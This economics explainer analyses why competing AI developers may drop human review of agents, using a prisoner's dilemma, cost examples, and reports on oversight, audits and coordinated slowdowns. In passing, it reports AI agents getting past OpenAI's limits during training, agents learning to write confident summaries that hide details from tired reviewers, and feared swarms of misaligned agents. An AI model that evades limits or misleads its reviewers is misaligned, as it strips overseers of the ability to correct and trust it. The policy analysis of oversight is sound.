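Remote assistants are only some of the people who support a robotaxi fleet. In November 2023, Waymo's rival Cruise said it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and its cars needed help 2% to 4% of the time. The *New York Times* reported the same month that Cruise employed about 1.5 workers per car, counting everyone who supported the fleet. At $40 an hour and 40 hours a week, 1.5 workers cost $2,400 a week for each car. If each car gave 133 rides a week, as the average Waymo car did, that would be $18 a ride, several times the cost of remote assistance alone. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

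Larger fleets can share assistants more efficiently. Suppose each car needs help 3% of the time, independently of the others. With 20 cars and one assistant, two or more cars need help at once about 12% of the time, so passengers regularly wait. With 1,000 cars and 50 assistants, the ratio is the same, but there is almost never a queue because more than 50 cars rarely need help at once. A big operator can therefore offer shorter waits or hire fewer people per car, which makes it harder for a small one to compete.

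That advantage disappears when many cars get stuck at the same time. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that many of them sent requests for an assistant to confirm what their sensors had detected. The requests arrived faster than people could answer them, and some stationary cars added to the traffic jams. Keeping twice as many assistants on duty would shorten the queue on the few days like that one, but at the wage in the table it would add about $1.18 to the cost of every ride all year.

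## Does competition push people out of the work?

Waymo pays for much of the damage when its cars crash or get stuck, so it has good reason to keep enough assistants on duty. But an AI developer that stops checking its agents' work keeps all the savings, while other people may suffer most of the harm. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and it can make the best choice for a company differ from the best choice for society.

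Suppose a review before a training run costs $1 million in staff time and $4 million in delay. On average it prevents $3 million of losses to the company and $10 million of losses to everyone else. The company gains $2 million by dropping the review, and society as a whole loses $8 million.

The gap between the damage an accident does and what the company responsible loses is largest for the worst accidents, because a company can't lose more than it has. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage came to $500 billion and the company responsible had $50 billion, it would pay only a tenth of the loss even if a court held it fully liable. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only as much on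 prevention as it would for a $50 billion accident.

Competition makes this worse by raising the cost of delay. A company without rivals can release a model a month late and still earn much of the same money, but a company with close rivals may lose customers for good. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

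### Two developers and one review

A simple game shows how two rival developers can both drop human review even though both would like to keep it. Each developer decides whether to keep or drop the review, and the numbers are what each earns.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **A drops review** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

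If developer B keeps review, developer A earns 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops review, A earns 2 by dropping it too and 1 by keeping it. A does better without review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop it and earn 2, although they would each have earned 3 if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the payoffs don't include the harm to outsiders.

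Suppose each developer had to pay 1.5 for dropping review. If its rival keeps review, a developer that drops it earns 2.5 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from keeping it. If its rival drops review, a developer that also drops it earns 0.5, which is less than the 1 from keeping it. Both developers therefore keep review, and neither pays the charge.

The charge could be a fine, a tax or the expected cost of liability. Any charge above 1 works, because a developer gains 1 by dropping review in either case. A charge of 0.8 would leave the developers worse off than no charge, since both would still drop review and end up with 1.2 each.

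Developers also compete repeatedly. Suppose they compete every quarter, each values next quarter's earnings at 90% of this quarter's, and each keeps review until it discovers that the other has stopped. Keeping review forever is then worth 30. A developer that drops review and is found out a quarter later gets only 22, because both earn 2 a quarter from then on. Cheating is more profitable only if it stays hidden for at least seven quarters. Rivals that can observe each other's laboratories may therefore keep review without any charge.

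That conclusion depends on developers expecting to deal with each other for a long time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that developers expect an early advantage to compound into a lasting lead once models help build their successors. A developer that thinks the next two quarters will settle the race has little future cooperation to lose.

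Pistillo and colleagues also use Amdahl's law to argue that the temptation to remove people grows as more of the work is automated. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. By that figure, removing the wait would make a session five times as fast. But an engineer may leave one session waiting while working in another, and a waiting session uses almost no computing power, so the company's gain is probably far smaller.

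Many of the people involved think real developers are in this game. A July 2026 statement from inside the leading laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Developers have some interest in saying this, since it excuses them from slowing down alone. The game's payoffs are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

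### Mistakes and reputation

In the game, dropping review always helps the developer that does it, but in practice it often doesn't, because an unchecked agent can ruin its own company's experiments. If the resulting mistakes reduced the developer's payoff by 1.5 on average, they would have the same effect as the charge, and both developers would keep review out of self-interest.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit AI progress in general (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A developer that can't tell whether its agents are working properly can't safely use more of them, however far ahead its rivals are. This gives companies a reason to keep the kinds of review that catch mistakes that would harm them, but little reason to keep checks that mainly benefit outsiders.

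The game also leaves out reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after a few recruits did this. Customers sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure is real but considers this effect, which he calls a "Race to the Top", a strong counterweight.

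Suppose a good reputation is worth 1.2 to a developer in easier hiring and extra sales, and the developer loses it by dropping review. Keeping review is then the better choice in both columns of the game. Amodei's evidence is anecdotal, and he has a company to promote, but the mechanism is plausible when researchers are scarce and can choose their employer. The mechanism only works for practices that recruits and customers can see, such as whether a product asks for permission before deleting a file. They can't easily tell whether anyone read the code behind the last training run.

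### More freedom in the laboratory than in the product

AI companies may give agents more autonomy internally than in the products they sell, partly because an in-house agent has no customer to satisfy. Most of the Microsoft developers surveyed by Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues wanted to approve AI's work before it took effect, and a company selling to them has to respect that. The same company can easily change the approval rules in its own laboratory.

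Selling agents to customers brings in fees, but using them in-house to save researchers' time also helps a developer build its next agent sooner. This is one reason Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect AI research to be automated before most other work. Their other reasons are that the work is mostly digital, that it has many clear measures of success, and that developers know their own workflows best.

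Outsiders usually can't study a model that a company uses only internally. METR could include unreleased models in its estimate of Anthropic's progress only because Anthropic let it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that recent high-profile incidents involved models the public could not use. A customer whose agent misbehaves can complain, sue or switch to a rival, but when a company's in-house agent misbehaves, the company often decides whether anyone else hears of it.

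Pistillo and colleagues use Anthropic's monitoring figures to estimate that people inspect one in a million or fewer transcripts of this activity. The estimate understates human involvement because it covers only people whose job is to look for misbehaviour, and leaves out engineers who direct agents and read the code they asked for.

Developers can't keep everything in-house, however, because they need revenue to pay for chips. If a new model would bring in $100 million a week more than the one on sale, keeping it private for ten weeks costs $1 billion in lost revenue, minus the value of the research done on the chips that would have served customers. Waiting makes sense only if ten weeks of exclusive use are worth more than that. Sarah Friar of OpenAI describes existing products as a direct route from research to customers, and the need for revenue should keep developers using that route.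 So a developer is more likely to give its own researchers a head start than to keep its best models private for years.

AI companies do not always oversee internal use of their models less strictly than customers' use, either. OpenAI monitors all of its customers' Astra requests that involve tools, at "significant compute cost", with a system similar to its internal one. Anthropic has gone further, with a restriction on in-house use that customers would have no reason to ask for. Freedom Bunker reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company does not let it work on future models, except for safety research.

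### Where OpenAI's chips went

OpenAI paused part of its training twice in 2026, after AI agents got past the company's limits during testing and training. The first pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to release. The second began after September 20, and EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that training resumed on October 1.

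The best evidence of what happens to resources when a company limits one system comes from a narrower restriction between the two pauses. On August 7, OpenAI moved its Astra model into higher-security research environments because of early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while that allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

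These percentages imply that Astra-class models accounted for about a quarter of the computing before the restriction and about a tenth a week later, in the workloads OpenAI analysed. Total computing in those workloads fell by only about 2%, so researchers who could no longer use their chips on Astra apparently found other uses for them within days.

In July, OpenAI shut down the service that its training ran on, then restored it with heavy restrictions. Reinforcement learning fell sharply across the board while teams rebuilt their workflows. This limit on a facility that many models shared reduced the total amount of work, at least for a while, whereas the August restriction on one model moved the work elsewhere. The July shutdown is therefore the more useful example for a regulator that wants to slow research as a whole.

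OpenAI's data cover only reinforcement learning workloads at one company for one week. Other things were changing too, since most of the Astra computing in the preceding weeks had gone to testing safety and security improvements. A chip that moves to a weaker model may also produce less progress. If a GPU-hour used on another model were worth half as much to OpenAI as one used on Astra, the shift would have made up for about 43% of the lost research value rather than 85%.

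The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes the result as measuring what a safety restriction achieves inside one company that wanted it to work. A restriction on one company might similarly move customers, investors and staff to its rivals. OpenAI's data can't show how many would move, because its researchers answer to the same managers and can change projects in an afternoon, while customers who switch companies have to replace contracts and software.

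The second pause also tested whether a developer would accept a burden that its rivals might avoid. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would be worthwhile for a company acting alone, because research teams would practically have to move into the buildings. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), OpenAI then found a less burdensome method, giving its models stored copies of web pages and simulated websites to practise on. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

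So two close rivals took on a similar burden within weeks of each other, though no law required it. The simple game doesn't easily explain this, but both companies had recently had embarrassing incidents of their own. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that OpenAI's own test attacks had found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave its models limited internet access. Self-interest encourages precautions most when they protect the company as well as the public, as OpenAI's did.

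### Reviewers who lose the ability to review

Even without competitors, a company's reviews of its agents' work may get worse over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that overseeing agents weakens the skills that oversight requires. People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely, and they forget what subtle mistakes look like once they no longer do the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same "irony of automation" in 1983, in which operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as it does more of the work.

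In the review rule, this lowers d, the chance of catching an error, so a manager who looks only at costs will cut reviews further. The remaining reviewers then get even less practice, so the way the company uses people makes them less useful and leads it to remove more of them.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a second loop that runs through training. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. When tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals can teach the agent to write confident summaries and leave out details that would make a person look more closely. Approval rates would rise whether or not the work had improved.

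Their remedies include having reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the agent's, rotating them between tasks, and barring people from reviewing work they would benefit from approving. They also want reviewers to keep doing some of the underlying work without AI. At $500 an hour, two unassisted hours a week would cost about $50,000 per engineer per year, and most of the benefit would come later, so a company in a close race will be tempted to skip this practice.

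Companies that sell AI agents can face much the same game as the two developers. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike designs meant to reduce their reliance on AI, even when the designs work. If one company's agent makes users stop and think while a rival's lets them click "approve", the first company may lose customers because its product is more careful.

Much of the evidence for this argument comes from aviation, medicine and studies of chatbots, and some of it is people's own reports of losing concentration. It is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is among AI researchers. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page to judge, while an agent takes actions for someone to authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people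 can't also learn to judge which actions to authorise.

Mitchell had gone further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), written with Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli. They argued that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and that nobody should build agents able to write and run their own code without human limits. The 2026 paper makes that position harder to put into practice, because a rule that keeps a person in the loop achieves little if that person can no longer judge the work. The rule would also have to protect the person's skill.

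### Letting outsiders look

In the repeated game, each developer's willingness to keep human review depended on how quickly it would discover that the other had stopped. Disclosure would shorten that time. If every developer had to report each quarter how much of its agents' work people still reviewed, and auditors checked the reports, hiding a change for seven quarters would be hard.

Several laboratory scientists have asked for rules of this kind. Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft co-wrote a September 2026 paper with Chan, Winter and others. They want policymakers to consider mandatory, standardised reports to governments and outside auditors, because the systems that matter most are first used internally and existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover this use or don't specify what to report. According to InfoCom, they signed in a personal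 capacity, so the paper doesn't commit their companies to anything. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment on it.

The reports would cover how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, who oversees the agents, and how the company decides to deploy them more widely. Chan, Winter and colleagues also ask how developers divide research spending between people, compute for experiments, and compute for AI workers. Economists need those figures to estimate whether compute will hold back faster research, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess at some of them.

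Pistillo and colleagues would focus on review and decisions, since agents already write most of the code. A count of lines of code would not show that a company had started letting an agent approve releases, but a report on who authorised each large training run would show whether an agent had made that decision.

A developer could comply with a reporting rule and still reveal little. For example, a report that people reviewed 10,000 changes doesn't show how long they spent on each. Auditors inside the company could find out, and Anthropic has let some in. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that since mid-October six METR researchers have had access to new Claude models with privileges similar to an employee's. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that evaluators are not getting the full access the companies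 promised, because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect.

Auditors' incentives also depend on who pays them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm that earns $200 million a year from one client has a strong reason to keep that client. Funding audits through a levy on all developers, and having a public body choose the auditor, would weaken that incentive.

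### Slowing down together

Reports would show that a race was under way but would not slow it. Anthropic argues that one company could pause at once, but that this would achieve much less than a joint pause because it would mainly change who is in front. Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also thinks verification would be hard, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and whoever secretly continued could take the lead.

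This argument follows the logic of the game, where a developer that is alone in keeping review earns 1. It is also convenient for the company making it, since each developer can use it to justify waiting for the others. Anthropic's own actions have since weakened it. Freedom Bunker reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse. If a company can delay training by six weeks and remain competitive, acting alone does less harm to its position than the argument implies.

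Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry on September 12, 2026. His plan had three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, safety standards and limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at coordination between governments worldwide. He suggested that the US government issue a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed federal rules but saw no need to wait for a waiver before starting.

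Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The plaintiffs accept that safety may require slower development, but they object to competitors deciding this among themselves. They do not object to companies asking the government for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

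The game shows why the two sides disagree. An agreement to keep review raises each developer's earnings from 2 to 3, and agreements that leave competitors better off are suspect under antitrust law. Customers might also gain if they get safer products, or lose if they get worse ones for the same price. A public rule could produce the same result without a private deal. It would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate, which is why Amodei calls regulation the most effective method.

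Some critics think the rules would mostly protect the companies that ask for them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it. The American Conservative warns that the rules could create a cartel because new companies could not afford to comply. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual sales at its third-quarter rate, but half the sales of a start-up with $100 million a year. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest applying the strictest rules only to companies at the frontier, which could avoid much of this harm. They also warn that a government could misuse such powers to slow every company except a favourite.

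Amodei's November essay proposed a more specific limit. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, new frontier models would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before helping to build their successors. People would study each new model during the wait.

The slowdown depends on how much better each model is than the last. Suppose a company trains a new model every 120 days and uses the old one during the wait. If each model speeds up research by 10%, a 14-day wait reduces the research done in those 120 days by about 1%, and a 90-day wait by about 7%. If each model doubles the speed, the reductions are about 6% and 38%. The rule would slow a developer only a little in ordinary times and most when its models were improving fastest. Because every developer would have to wait, none would fall behind a rival by complying.

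A rule in one country does not bind companies elsewhere. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American developers halved their pace while Chinese developers maintained theirs, the lead would last one to two years. It could last longer if Chinese progress depends partly on learning from American models. Amodei wants export controls to preserve the lead and considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. A treaty seems unlikely soon, since President Trump has told the United Nations that the United States will reject any "globalist" plan to control AI.

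All these proposals assume that being a few months ahead is worth a lot. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a reason to doubt this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. If a hospital needs two years to reorganise around a new model, a developer gains little by reaching the hospital three months early.

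In the game, customers who adopt AI slowly would reduce both the reward for being the only developer to drop review and the penalty for being the only one to keep it. If the payoffs in those two cases were 2.9 and 2.2 instead of 4 and 1, each developer would do better to keep review whatever its rival did, even without a charge. But AI developers reorganise much faster than hospitals, as Anthropic's rapid handover of work to Claude shows. Slow adoption therefore does more to keep people involved in using AI products than in building them.
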